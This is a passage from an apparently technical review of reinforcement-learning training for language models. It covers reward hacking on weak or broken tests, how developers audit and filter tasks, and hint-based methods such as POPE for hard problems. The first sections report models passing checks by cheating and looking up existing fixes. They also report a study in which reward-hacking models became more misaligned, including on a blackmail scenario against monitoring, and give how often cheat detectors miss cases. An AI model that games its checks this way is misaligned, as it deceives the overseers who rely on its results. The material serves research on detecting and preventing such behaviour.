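Zhong and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with models cheating more on the impossible versions of easy bug reports than on those of hard ones. The two results are consistent if difficulty affects p and h separately. In the games, a harder puzzle makes honest success less likely, but the loophole stays just as easy to use. In ImpossibleBench, p is zero at every difficulty level, and cheating is harder in a complicated program because the model still has to navigate the code. The effect on training depends on how hard the honest route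 is compared with the dishonest one.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gives enough figures to calculate the honest share. In its puzzles, a model sees some trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and is asked for a general rule that explains the labels. A weak check accepts any answer that reproduces the labels, even a list of the labels themselves. A stricter check renames the trains first, so a list fails but a real rule still works. The table shows results for GPT-5 nano, a small model from 2025, on 250 puzzles per level.

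| Level | Found a real rule | Passed only the weak check | Honest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Easy | 74% | 15% | 83% |
| Medium | 12% | 59% | 17% |
| Hard | 3% | 74% | 4% |

The honest share falls because the model finds fewer real rules and cheats more. The larger GPT-5 mini, at its highest reasoning setting, still had an honest share of 65% on the hard puzzles. GPT-5 nano accounted for nearly three-quarters of the shortcuts that Helff and colleagues counted, so their overall trend depends heavily on one weak model.

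*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that, on real coding tasks, attempts to look up an existing answer were rare on easy problems and concentrated on the hardest ones, even though the test environment no longer contained any answers. Faulty tasks also seem to make cheating more likely. *EvilGenie* (2025) found much higher rates of cheating on nine programming problems whose tests were ambiguous or contradicted the problem statement.

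A model's rate in one setting says little about its rate in another, however. Four models appear in both of the more recent comparisons.

| Model | Passed contradictory tests (*ALEval*) | Used a planted loophole (Roth and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76% | 26% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 2% | 23% |

GPT-5.4 cheated far more than Qwen3.6 Plus in the first test and less than half as often in the second. Claude Opus 4.6 passed only 4% of the *ALEval* problems, but it tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode tasks, according to figures from the evaluator METR in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026). A trainer therefore can't look up a model's h and has to measure it on the tasks in question.

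### What training on a weak check does

All these results describe how finished models behave. They don't show that hard or broken tasks taught the models to cheat. Helff and colleagues found shortcuts only in models that had gone through RLVR, but they had to assume how developers had trained the closed models.

Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B on the train puzzles for about 500 steps each, rewarding one using the weak check and the other using the strict one. All other settings were identical. Throughout training, they scored both copies with both checks, on a scale up to 10.

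For the copy trained on the weak check, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the weak check's score kept climbing while the strict check's score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. For the copy trained on the strict check, the gap stayed near zero. Both runs used the same model, puzzles and number of steps, so the weak check caused the cheating. There was only one run of each kind, so the experiment can't show how much the timing or size of the gap would vary between runs. It also used puzzles that the model could sometimes solve honestly.

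*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) used GRPO to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 LiveCodeBench problems that had no honest solution, because they were given incorrect tests in the manner of ImpossibleBench. The prompt hinted at the loopholes. Within 24 steps, the runs that learned to cheat were cheating in nearly 100% of attempts. The formula predicts this when p is zero, because only cheating can earn a reward.

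The models that learned to cheat also behaved worse outside programming. Jose and Stastny tested the models in simulated scenarios, including one in which the model could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a monitoring system. They combined ten measures into one misalignment score, which rose as models learned to cheat but did not rise in runs where the model never did.

A control run used the same environment with the loopholes closed, and its models ended up less misaligned than the ones that had learned to cheat. If the control's tests were still incorrect, every attempt would have failed, GRPO would have made no update, and the model would hardly have changed. In that case, the control shows that closing loopholes prevents the harm, but not that honest success on the same tasks would be harmless.

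Another comparison suggests that the wider harm depends on how the model interprets its cheating. When the training prompt described reward hacking as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment score stayed close to that of models that had not learned to cheat. Teaching models the same idea beforehand with about 56,000 synthetic documents did not prevent misalignment. Those models expressed approval of reward hacking, but after training their misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models without the documents.

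Other experiments found weaker effects. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that training Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b to cheat produced no such spread to other behaviour. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of loophole, on which reinforcement learning produced less cheating than the researchers had expected. They suspect that Qwen3 models don't readily carry a habit of cheating from one problem to the next. A model also learns nothing from a loophole it never tries, since h is then zero. Jose and Stastny removed that obstacle by giving hints, so their runs show what happens once a model knows about a loophole, but little about how often it would find one unaided.

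A model can also learn to cheat from fine-tuning on its own solutions. Wang (2026) presents Countdown-Code, a small environment in which a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the check. A small fraction of cheating solutions in the fine-tuning data was enough to teach the model to cheat. A STaR-style loop that keeps every passing solution would collect such examples from tasks where only cheating passes the tests.

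### How MiMo-V2.6 cleans and audits its tasks

The report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi, a large Chinese developer, deals with this problem. Coding makes up 68% of its reinforcement learning tasks, and the checks begin before training.

1. Tests that require something the task description never mentions get revised or removed. For tasks with a known repair, the relevant tests must fail without it and pass with it, with the same results in eight repeated runs.
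2. A model attempts each task four times. A second model decides from the description what a correct solution needs, and compares its own verdict on each attempt with the test result. A pass that it judges wrong suggests that the tests check too little, and a failure that it judges correct suggests that they are too strict.
3. Xiaomi removes leftover files that could reveal the solution and restricts network access. Another model then searches the environments for loopholes, and the team closes whatever it finds and repeats the search until it comes up empty.

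During training, a grading model compares the attempts in mixed groups. If it confirms that an attempt relied on a leaked answer, the program sets that attempt's score to zero before calculating the advantages. If the cheat was the only success in its group, every attempt in the group then counts as wrong, and the group produces no update. The order matters because calculating the advantages first would still reward the cheat.

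*MiMo-V2.6* reports that confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the run. The true rate may be higher. In Zhong and colleagues' more complex tasks, language models used to look for cheating caught only 42% to 65% of known cases. If Xiaomi's grader missed as many, a detected rate of 2% would mean a true rate of about 3% to 5%. Its grader compares several attempts side by side and can run extra tests, so it may catch more.

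The cleaning may also have missed loopholes. Gui cites an analysis by the testing company Vals.ai titled *Two-Thirds of MiMo v2.6's Coding Tasks Leak the Answer*. If the final run used those tasks, the search for loopholes stopped too early. In Gui's own tests, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, the smaller of the two models, was also among those that looked for existing answers.

### What removing intractable tasks can and cannot fix

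Dropping broken tasks removes the cases where only cheating is rewarded. The benefit may be out of proportion to their number, because a trick the model learns on a few broken tasks can raise h on all the others. Dropping very hard tasks helps similarly, because cheating is more likely to outnumber honest success on them.

But models also cheat on tasks they can solve. In June 2026, Jain, at the coding-software company Cursor, reported an audit of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of the successful attempts audited, the model had looked up the existing fix instead of working one out. Without access to existing fixes, its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. If the audited attempts were typical, Opus had looked up the fix for about 55% of all tasks. Since its score fell by only 14 points, it could apparently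 have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix. A filter based on difficulty would have kept them, because the model often passes them.

Pass rates can't reliably identify broken tasks, meaning those where only cheating passes the tests. Once a model cheats successfully on half its attempts at a broken task, the task looks moderately difficult and passes the usual filters. Remeasuring difficulty during training helps with hard problems that can be solved without cheating, but it could also bring broken tasks back into the training set. A person or an automated check therefore has to examine how the attempts passed.

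Repairing a task is better than dropping it, when possible. The SWE-Gym audit showed that adding a single sentence can be enough to turn a task that could lead to cheating into a useful problem. Closing the loopholes matters even more for hard tasks with sound tests. If h is zero, every reward is for an honest solution no matter how small p is, but the task gives no signal until the model first solves it.

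## Programming problems that stay unsolved for hundreds of steps and are then learned

A hard task with sound tests is worth keeping only if the model eventually solves it at least once. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on programming puzzles it had failed on every attempt. Its success rate stayed close to zero for about 450 updates, then rose quickly to nearly 100%.

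### The puzzles and the training

The puzzles build on Manufactoria, an online game from 2010 in which players design factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a coloured tape. A factory can remove the colour at the front of the tape, add a colour at the end, and route the robot according to what it reads. Sun and colleagues replaced the game's drawings with a small programming language, which the prompt explains, and wrote new puzzles so that the model could not have seen the solutions before. In the main family of puzzles, HAS, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

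Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. The 12,800 failures on the 100 test puzzles put its average pass rate below about 0.023% at 95% confidence. The filters that many developers apply before training would have removed the whole family of puzzles.

GRPO made no progress with an all-or-nothing reward (1 for passing every test, 0 otherwise), because every program in every group failed at least one test. Sun and colleagues therefore began with partial credit, scoring each program by the share of tests it passed. If four programs pass 5, 5, 6 and 8 of ten tests, their advantages are −0.82, −0.82, 0 and +1.63, so the update favours the program that passed 8, even though it is still wrong.

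With partial credit alone, the average score levelled off after about 100 updates, when fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test. One likely reason is that a program can earn partial credit without solving the puzzle. For example, a factory that rejects every robot passes every test in which rejection is correct. The researchers used partial credit only as a warm-up and then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward.

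| Phase | Reward | Updates | Programs that pass every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warm-up | All or nothing | – | Stays at zero |
| Warm-up | Share of tests passed | About 100 | Below 0.01% |
| Plateau | All or nothing | About 450 | Below 1% |
| After the rise | All or nothing | – | Nearly 100% |

The plateau probably contained more training signal than you would expect from the success rate. Each update used 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles, for a total of 768. Even at a pass rate of 0.01%, there would be about one success every 13 updates and about 35 over the whole plateau. Each would probably be the only success among the 16 attempts at its puzzle, which would give it a large advantage. These updates would be hard to distinguish from no learning on a chart of the pass rate.

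Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, a term researchers first used for small networks that memorise their training examples and only much later start to generalise. The jump also occurred with a larger model, Nemotron-14B, on the same puzzles. The published settings list a single random seed, so the plateau could be shorter or longer in a repeat. Training took about three days for 1,000 updates on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

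In a second set of problems, the model wrote programs to calculate where a bouncing ball will be at a given time. It could already solve a few of these, so the researchers skipped the warm-up. Its success rate stayed near zero until about update 200, then jumped to about 70%. The trained model also solved 60–70% of problems that combined two features it had practised separately, such as gravity and a moving box. It solved few of the hardest versions, and almost no problems in which the ball repeats a perfectly regular path.

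### What shortened the plateau and what failed to end it

Sun and colleagues tried to make the rise come earlier through experience replay. They stored successful programs and added up to three of them to the group when the same puzzle came up again. The rise did come earlier, but the model then took longer to reach its final level. In another version, the model also saw which tests its program had failed and could continue from there. This made the rise come earlier too, but training became less stable, and the model often stuck to its original wrong program.

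Easier puzzles could replace the warm-up if they required a similar method. The researchers first trained the model on basic puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families of about equal difficulty. In one family, the factory must identify tapes that match a repeating pattern, and training on it led to near-complete success on HAS. In the other, the factory must read the colours as a binary number and compare it with a threshold. The model's success rate on HAS stayed low after training on that family.

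Neither the warm-up nor longer training works on every problem family. On a harder family called PREPEND, the partial score rose a little and levelled off, and no program ever passed every test. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) reports a similar failure on a graph-search task that the model initially could not solve at all. Denser rewards, incentives for variety and finer assignment of credit all failed to produce a first success. Adding easier examples to the training set produced one without any change to the training method. Prakash and Buvanesh had to write their own versions of several of the failed methods, so some of the failures may come from their implementations.

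These results are compatible if partial credit helps only when a higher score means a program is closer to a full solution, and if easier problems help only when they give the model practice at something required to solve the hard ones.

### How gradual change can produce a sudden rise

Suppose a model must get six steps right to solve a puzzle, and it gets each one right with probability s, independently of the others. Its pass rate is then s⁶.

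| Success per step (s) | Pass rate (s⁶) | Chance of a success in a group of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.07% | 1.2% |
| 0.4 | 0.41% | 6.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 22% |
| 0.6 | 4.7% | 53% |
| 0.7 | 12% | 87% |
| 0.8 | 26% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 53% | Nearly 100% |

Doubling s from 0.3 to 0.6 multiplies the pass rate by 64. An increase of 0.1 in s adds a third of a percentage point to the pass rate at the top of the table and 27 points at the bottom. Steady progress on the steps therefore barely changes the pass rate for a long time, then raises it sharply. A trainer could see this progress much earlier on a logarithmic chart of the pass rate.

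Training also speeds up as the pass rate rises, because successes become more frequent. Suppose a single adjustable score controls s, and the model follows the exact gradient of the pass rate. The pass rate is then below 1% for about five-sixths of the time it takes s to rise from 0.3 to 0.9. GRPO gives rare successes more weight, which reduces this share to about half when groups are very large.

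For this to work, the steps have to improve while nearly every complete attempt fails. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses when a reward for the final answer can improve the steps. If every wrong step makes a reward less likely, a correct step has a clear advantage, and the number of updates needed grows only with the square of the number of steps. The parity task, which is to decide whether a list contains an odd or even number of ones, lacks this property. Every wrong chain of steps gives the right answer half the time, so a reward doesn't show which steps to keep.

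Other problems in the training set can also improve the steps. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that a large gap in difficulty between shorter and longer problems leads to a long plateau and then a rapid rise. During the plateau, the few rewards on the longer problems come mostly from lucky guesses. Meanwhile, training on the shorter problems, even once the model has nearly mastered them, keeps improving the skills that both kinds need.

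Sun and colleagues did not measure the individual steps of a solution, so gradual improvement is a plausible but undemonstrated explanation for their curve.

### Do the steps succeed independently?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* by training models only on single steps, each of which combined two elements. They used four symbolic systems, including the moves of a Rubik's cube and a simplified cipher machine. The test problems were chains of two to five such steps.

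Before training, the models had failed some of these chains in all 128 attempts. After 100 updates on single operations, they solved 22.6% of those chains at least 12.5% of the time, with an average success rate of about 60% on this group. These rates are far above the 2.3% limit that 128 failures imply, so luck in the first test can't explain the change. Practice on single operations made these chains solvable, even though the models never attempted them in training.

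The researchers also measured the accuracy of each step separately, multiplied the results, and compared the product with accuracy on the whole chain. The correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.96. That is good evidence that chains succeed when their steps do, but a weak test of whether the steps succeed independently, because the correlation would still be perfect if every chain's accuracy were ten times the product.

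Steps can also succeed or fail together. Suppose the model has understood the rules in half of its attempts, where s is 0.5, and misread them in the other half, where s is 0.1. The average is 0.3, but the pass rate on six steps is 0.78%, about 11 times what it would be if the steps were independent. In the extreme case, where all six steps are either right or wrong together, the pass rate equals s, so it rises gradually when s does. The six-step calculation therefore illustrates why the rise can be steep, but it is not a forecast of the pass rate. A strict test of independence would score every step within the same attempts and compare how often all of them are right with the product of their separate success rates.

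Single-step training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had previously done well, while the Qwen models declined much less. A problem that depends on one of those operations could become harder for the model during training.

### Competition problems that mostly stayed unsolved

Results are less encouraging on ordinary training sets, which contain a mixture of problems. Zhu and Han tracked the 147 competition problems that Qwen3-1.7B had failed in all 64 attempts, while the model was trained with GRPO for 1,200 updates on the full set of 2,000. At each checkpoint, the model made eight new attempts at each of the 147. The share with at least one success rose from 2.2% to about 24% within 300 to 400 updates and then stopped rising.

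Zhu and Han conclude that most of these problems are excluded from learning throughout training. This conclusion is too strong, because eight failures are compatible with a pass rate of up to 31%. If all 147 problems were equally hard, solving 24% of them in eight attempts would imply a pass rate of about 3.4%, roughly ten times the starting value. The average can't show whether a quarter of the problems became solvable or all of them became somewhat easier. Some may also have stayed unsolved for other reasons. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much stronger model, failed 11 of them, and the limit of 8,192 tokens may have cut other attempts short.

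The Manufactoria puzzles probably turned out so differently because they share a method. The number of attempts doesn't explain the difference, since Sun and colleagues' plateau used about 470 per puzzle, fewer than the 610 or so per problem in Zhu and Han's run. With a pass rate of 0.01%, a single problem has only a 6% chance of at least one success in 610 attempts. At the same rate, the 742 training puzzles in HAS would together produce about 35 successes during the plateau, and the model can learn something about all the other puzzles from each success.

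Another result from the same run suggests that the attempts at the unsolved problems contributed little. Zhu and Han held out 22 further problems that the model had failed in all 64 attempts. GRPO raised single-attempt accuracy on these from 0.6% to 23.9%. The sample is small, but the model did at least as well on it as on the unsolved problems it had practised. Most of the improvement on the 147 therefore probably came from training on the other problems.

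### What a first success changes

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined what happens once a model has solved a hard problem. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had solved 60 of 353 hard physics problems at least once in 32 attempts. Yang trained the model on those 60, with 64 attempts at each problem every two or three updates. The solve rate on the 60 problems rose from 10% to 28%, but it did not measurably change on the other 293 or on a separate set of 87 hard problems.

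Replaying earlier successes raised the final figure only to 31%, and Yang concludes that replay merely shortens the wait. Most of the new solutions were not copies of the stored ones. Progress was fastest on problems the model solved in one to six of eight attempts. Its solve rate on these was 16 to 18 points higher at the next visit, compared with 2 to 5 points higher on other problems.

Training on hard problems might still help a model solve similar ones. Yang tested this by pairing each of 160 hard training problems with an easier twin that used the same physics and method in a new setting. Scores on the twins of problems that had earned a reward in the second half of an ordinary training run improved by 9.6 points more than scores on the other twins, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 18.2. Part of that difference arose because the model more often finished its answer within the length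 limit. The rest was not clearly above zero in most versions of the analysis, and the rewarded problems also differed in kind from the others, so the test doesn't settle whether training on a hard problem helps with similar ones.

Yang trained one model in these runs, mostly once per setting and for no more than 60 updates. That is too short to show a rise after several hundred updates, like the one on HAS.

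Yang's comparison of 20 published models with the models they started from covers much longer training. It measures the accuracy gained on problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the accuracy lost on problems that the trained model got wrong in all eight. The net gain was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Training length was only weakly correlated with the number of newly solved problems (the rank correlation was 0.13). None of the test sets resembles a large family of puzzles with one common method, so the result doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues. But it suggests that such jumps are rare when models train on ordinary mixtures and are tested on ordinary problems.

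### Discard, retest or keep trying

Permanently removing a problem makes sense if it is broken, but repeated failure before training is a poor reason to do so. In Zhu and Han's run, the model solved about a quarter of the unsolved problems at least once after a few hundred updates. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the model learned to solve more than a fifth of the never-solved chains fairly reliably without practicing them directly.

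It is usually better to set aside an isolated hard problem and retest it later, because most of its improvement seems to come from training on other problems. In Zhu and Han's run, the 147 problems used about 90,000 attempts. Testing each one with 16 attempts after every 100 updates would have taken about 28,000. Sixteen attempts produce at least one success on about 80% of problems whose pass rate has reached 0.1, but on only 15% of those at 0.01, so failing one test should not rule a problem out. Once a problem has a success that is neither a lucky guess nor a cheat, it should return to regular training, since repeated attempts helped at that stage in Yang's experiment.

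Continued attempts are easier to justify for a large family of problems that share a method. The trainer needs to count successes across the whole family, because a few successes can lead to a rise in the pass rate even while it still rounds to zero. The plateau in Sun and colleagues' work lasted about 346,000 attempts. If that many attempts at a family produce no success, its average pass rate is almost certainly below 0.001%, and more of the same training is unlikely to help. The trainer then needs to change what the model tries, for example by giving it easier problems with the same method or the start of a known solution.

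## POPE: starting the model from part of a known solution

Many problems that a model never solves already have a written solution, and the first few lines of that solution may be enough to get the model started. In Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE), Qu and colleagues give the model those lines as a hint during training but not when it is used afterwards. "Privileged" refers to information the model won't have later, and "on-policy" means that it learns only from its own attempts.

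Their hard set has 256 mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed in all 128 attempts. Before giving the model hints, they tried to get it to solve some of these problems unaided.

### Three exploration methods that failed

The first was an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for being uncertain about its next token, in the hope that more varied attempts will include a correct one. The share of problems solved within eight attempts stayed close to that of plain GRPO, while entropy rose sharply early in training and stayed high. This is to be expected, because in an all-wrong group only the bonus and the KL penalty drive the update, and neither depends on whether an approach works. Extra randomness also makes a long solution less likely to be correct. If each of 1,000 tokens is acceptable with probability 0.999, the whole solution is correct 37% of the time. At 0.99 per token, that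 falls to 0.004%.

The second method was looser clipping. GRPO limits how much one update can raise a token's probability. With a typical cap of 1.2, an update stops raising a token's probability from 0.01 once it reaches 0.012. *DAPO* raised the cap so that unusual tokens in successful attempts could gain more. On the hard set, a higher cap solved no more problems, and entropy again grew out of control. Qu and colleagues think the rare successes cause this. They contain many tokens that the model finds improbable, often words such as "Wait" or "maybe" that signal a change of direction and can be followed by almost anything. One update takes probability away from the model's usual tokens but is too small to make the new solution likely, so the model mainly becomes less certain.

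The third was to train for pass@k instead of the pass rate p. The gradient of pass@k is

∇[1 − (1 − p)^k] = k(1 − p)^(k−1) × ∇p.

On any single problem, this gradient points in the same direction as ∇p, so the new objective changes only how much each problem counts. For k = 8, the factor multiplying ∇p is 7.5 at a pass rate of 0.01 and 0.06 at 0.5. In theory, this favours hard problems, but when every attempt fails, the estimated gradient is zero for any k.

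In the experiments, larger values of k solved fewer hard problems. Qu and colleagues point out that the method also gives some reward to wrong attempts, which narrows the gap between the rewards for success and failure. By their formula, if one attempt in eight succeeds, each failure receives (k − 1)/7 of the success's reward. That is 43% for k = 4 and 100% for k = 8, so at k = 8 the group gives no signal even though it contains a success. This explanation works less well for small k, because the formula also multiplies all the rewards by k, making the gap wider at k = 4 (0.29) than at k = 1 (0.125).

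### How easy problems get in the way

Qu and colleagues tested whether easier problems teach the model skills it needs for hard ones by adding 256 problems that the model solved about 30% of the time. The model improved faster on the hard set at first, but it soon levelled off below what training on the hard set alone achieved. Adding problems that the model solved 60% of the time gave an even worse result.

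Qu and colleagues call this ray interference, a term from earlier research on reinforcement learning. All problems share the same parameters, and the problems that already earn rewards influence those parameters most. Their formula, like Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a problem's influence is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its pass rate. This is 0.21 for a pass rate of 0.3, but about 0.006, or 37 times less, for the hard set's average pass rate before training, 0.0057. Training therefore first makes the model more likely to repeat whatever works on the easy problems. That may also make its attempts at the hard ones less varied, so a first success becomes less likely.

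A smaller experiment used one hard problem and one easy one. When trained on the hard problem alone, the model often received no reward until a lucky success, which training then quickly reinforced. When an unrelated easy problem was added, the model mastered the easy problem but took much longer to learn the hard one. An easy problem worded as similarly as possible to the hard one did less harm, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it helped. According to the main text, it slightly sped up learning, but according to a figure caption, the model needed many more steps than with the hard problem alone. Learning was fastest with a hinted copy of the hard problem. The untrained model solved the related problem, the unrelated problem and the hinted copy about equally often, so their difficulty can't explain the differences in learning speed.

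Part of the slowdown in the larger experiment may simply come from fewer attempts at the hard problems. If the runs had the same number of updates, adding 256 easy problems would have halved those attempts. But POPE's hinted copies also take up half of the attempts, and performance on the unhinted problems still improved.

These results are consistent with those of Sun and colleagues, who found that practice on easier puzzles helped when the harder ones required a similar method. Most easy problems in a general training set don't share a method with a given hard one.

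### How POPE chooses and uses its hints

POPE prepares the hints once, before training.

1. For each hard problem, the program takes a written solution and cuts it at evenly spaced points.
2. The untrained model continues from each cut. The program keeps the shortest opening from which the model reaches the right answer at least once. If no opening works, it picks a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution.
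3. The program adds this opening to the problem, with an instruction to study the partial solution and continue from where it stops.
4. The model trains with GRPO on equal numbers of hinted and unhinted copies of the hard problems.

Suppose the written solution to 17 × 24 is "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408", and the model always calculates 17 × 4 as 58. If it is given only the first step, it still gets the second wrong, so the hint has to include both. The model must then do the addition itself, whereas in STaR's rationalization it sees the answer and has to justify it. A short hint also leaves the model more of the problem to practise on.

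The training program updates the model only on what it writes after the hint and never rewards it for reproducing the hint. The known solution can therefore differ in style from anything the model would produce.

### Why the skill carries over to unhinted problems

The model gets no hints in use, so training on hinted problems has to improve its unhinted attempts. Suppose the model reaches a useful halfway point without a hint with probability r and completes the solution from there with probability c. The pass rate is then r × c. If r is 0.02 and c is 0.01, the pass rate is 0.0002, and only about one group of eight attempts in 600 contains a success. Hinted attempts start at the halfway point, so they can train c directly. Once c reaches 0.5, the unhinted pass rate is 0.01, even if r hasn't changed. About one group in 13 then contains a success, and ordinary training can start to improve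 r.

This works only if the model can reach a point similar to where the hint ends without being given the hint. Qu and colleagues argue that this is more likely with reasoning models because they often go back over earlier steps. When working from a hint, such a model restates the problem, rechecks the lines it was given and sometimes starts again, so it also practises from points near the beginning, which it could reach without help.

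To test this, they changed the instruction to tell the model to continue without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any part of the hint. The model then solved more problems with hints but did worse on the same problems without them, as the explanation predicts. One example asks for the largest possible value of a sum over numbers arranged in a circle, and the hint makes each number much smaller than the one before. Without the hint, the model trained with the normal instruction also tried making the later numbers small, while the model trained with the changed instruction tried making all the numbers equal.

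The experiment also fits a simpler explanation, that the model does partly imitate the hint, but in its own style. When the model restates the hint in its own words, it is rewarded for those words, so it learns to write the missing steps itself. The changed instruction prevents this.

### What the hints added

The table gives the main results, all without hints. HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. Neither it nor AIME was part of the training.

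| Training | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57% | 7.42% | 48.13% | 29.06% |
| Hard problems only | 13.55% | 32.89% | 49.58% | 31.04% |
| Hard, with hints (POPE) | 15.50% | 42.53% | 53.12% | 37.81% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.22% | 23.81% | 57.19% | 37.19% |
| The same, with hints | 14.32% | 38.93% | 58.75% | 38.12% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.24% | 25.12% | 61.88% | 37.03% |
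| The same, with hints | 13.98% | 36.42% | 62.01% | 40.45% |
| Imitating full solutions | 2.00% | 12.37% | 33.89% | 24.50% |

The largest improvement in pass@1 on the hard set, from 0.57% to 13.55%, came from training without hints. The model had failed each of these problems 128 times, but about one in 175 fresh attempts succeeded. At that rate, roughly 4% of groups of eight attempts contain a success, which was evidently enough for GRPO to improve the model.

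Hints added only two points to pass@1 but almost ten to pass@16, so they mainly helped the model solve more problems at least once. Dividing pass@1 by pass@16 gives a rough success rate on the problems the model can solve at all, which is about 41% after training on hard problems alone and 36% with hints.

With 1,000 easy problems and no hints, the model could still solve a quarter of the hard set within 16 attempts, but by the same calculation its success rate on that quarter was only about 9%. Interference seems to have kept the model from becoming reliable on problems it had begun to solve. Adding hints brought the rate back to 38%.

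The hard set is also part of the training data, so some of these gains could come from memorised answers. The competitions are a better test of general ability, and the benefit of hints on them depends on the mixture. With 1,000 easy problems in the mixture, hints added 3.4 points on HMMT and almost nothing on AIME, the easier of the two. Adding the easy problems raised AIME scores far more than the hints did.

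POPE doesn't train on the written solutions directly because fine-tuning on them made the model worse on both competitions, as the last row shows. Qu and colleagues explain that long fine-tuning makes the model memorise the solutions and lose variety, while stopping early leaves it unable to write well in either its own style or that of the solutions. They also tried fine-tuning on the hint followed by a correct continuation from the model. The resulting model scored 5.14% on the hard set, and after GRPO training it solved hardly any more problems than the original model did after GRPO.

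### Weaker hints, shrinking hints

Starting from part of a solution commits the model to one approach. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaf-GRPO* that this discourages it from finding others. Their method gives no hints for the first 15% of training, because many early failures disappear once the model has learned the expected answer format. After that, the model gets up to three kinds of hint on each problem it still fails, starting with the vaguest. The first names a useful concept, the second outlines a plan and the third gives a concrete step. For 17 × 24, these might be "split one factor into tens and units", "work out 17 × 20 and 17 × 4, then add" and "17 × 4 = 68". The first successful attempt replaces one of the failures in the original group.

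Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 50.9% over seven benchmarks when trained with Scaf-GRPO, compared with 45.2% with GRPO. The headline result, a 44.3% relative gain on AIME 2024, amounts to four more problems solved out of 30. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the hints from reference solutions, so this method needs reference solutions too.

Some evidence goes against the objection. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, found that models trained with solution openings could learn to reject a poor strategy even when the opening contained it. Their method, PrefixRL, takes its openings from the model's own rare successes. They sample each hard problem until the model solves it once, then reuse that success throughout training. Even counting this sampling, PrefixRL reached a given training reward with half the computation needed by fine-tuning on the same successes followed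 by reinforcement learning. Training only on problems with openings also improved performance on the problems without them, an effect they call back-generalization.

A hint that is the right length at the start of training can become too long as the model improves. Eventually every hinted attempt succeeds, and the group again gives no signal. Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, therefore adjusts the length of the hints to keep about half of the attempts succeeding. Every ten updates, the program measures the success rate and lengthens or shortens all the hints together, with somewhat longer ones for harder problems. Over the last fifth of training, it shrinks them to nothing.

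After training with this method, AdaPrefix-GRPO, Qwen3-1.7B solved 48.2% of 1,000 hard problems kept out of training. With the same amount of training computation, it solved 36.2% using hints of fixed length and 30.1% using GRPO. Most of the gain came from adjusting the hints during training, since leaving out the final withdrawal of hints lowered the score only to 44.8%. The comparison excludes the computation used to calibrate the hints beforehand. Beliaev has not released the code.

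The trained model also solved about 17% of the training problems that it had originally failed in 16 attempts. This is a weaker test than POPE's because 16 failures are compatible with a pass rate of up to 17%, so the model could probably have learned to solve many of these problems through ordinary training.

In *AutoScaffold* by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), a second language model periodically reads the attempts and writes, revises or withdraws the hints. This beat training without hints by up to two points on mathematics and by 7.2 points on simulated household tasks. On the household tasks, a fixed set of ready-made hints did 8.1 points worse than no hints, which suggests that hints have to suit what the model can currently do.

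### Should the update include the hint?

When a hinted attempt succeeds, the program can make it more probable given the hint or given the bare problem. POPE and Scaf-GRPO do the first and rely on the skill carrying over. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, do the second, because the model will face the bare problem in use. They multiply each token's weight by

(its probability without the hint) / (its probability with the hint).

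A token that is likely only because of the hint then earns little credit.

For whole attempts, let p be the pass rate without the hint and q the pass rate with it. The weighting replaces each attempt's probability with the hint by its probability without it, so successes contribute p to the average weight over all hinted attempts. Successes make up a share q of those attempts, so their own average weight is p/q. Similarly, the average weight of the failures is (1 − p)/(1 − q). If the hint raises the pass rate from 0.001 to 0.5, successes keep 0.2% of their credit on average, and failures count about double.

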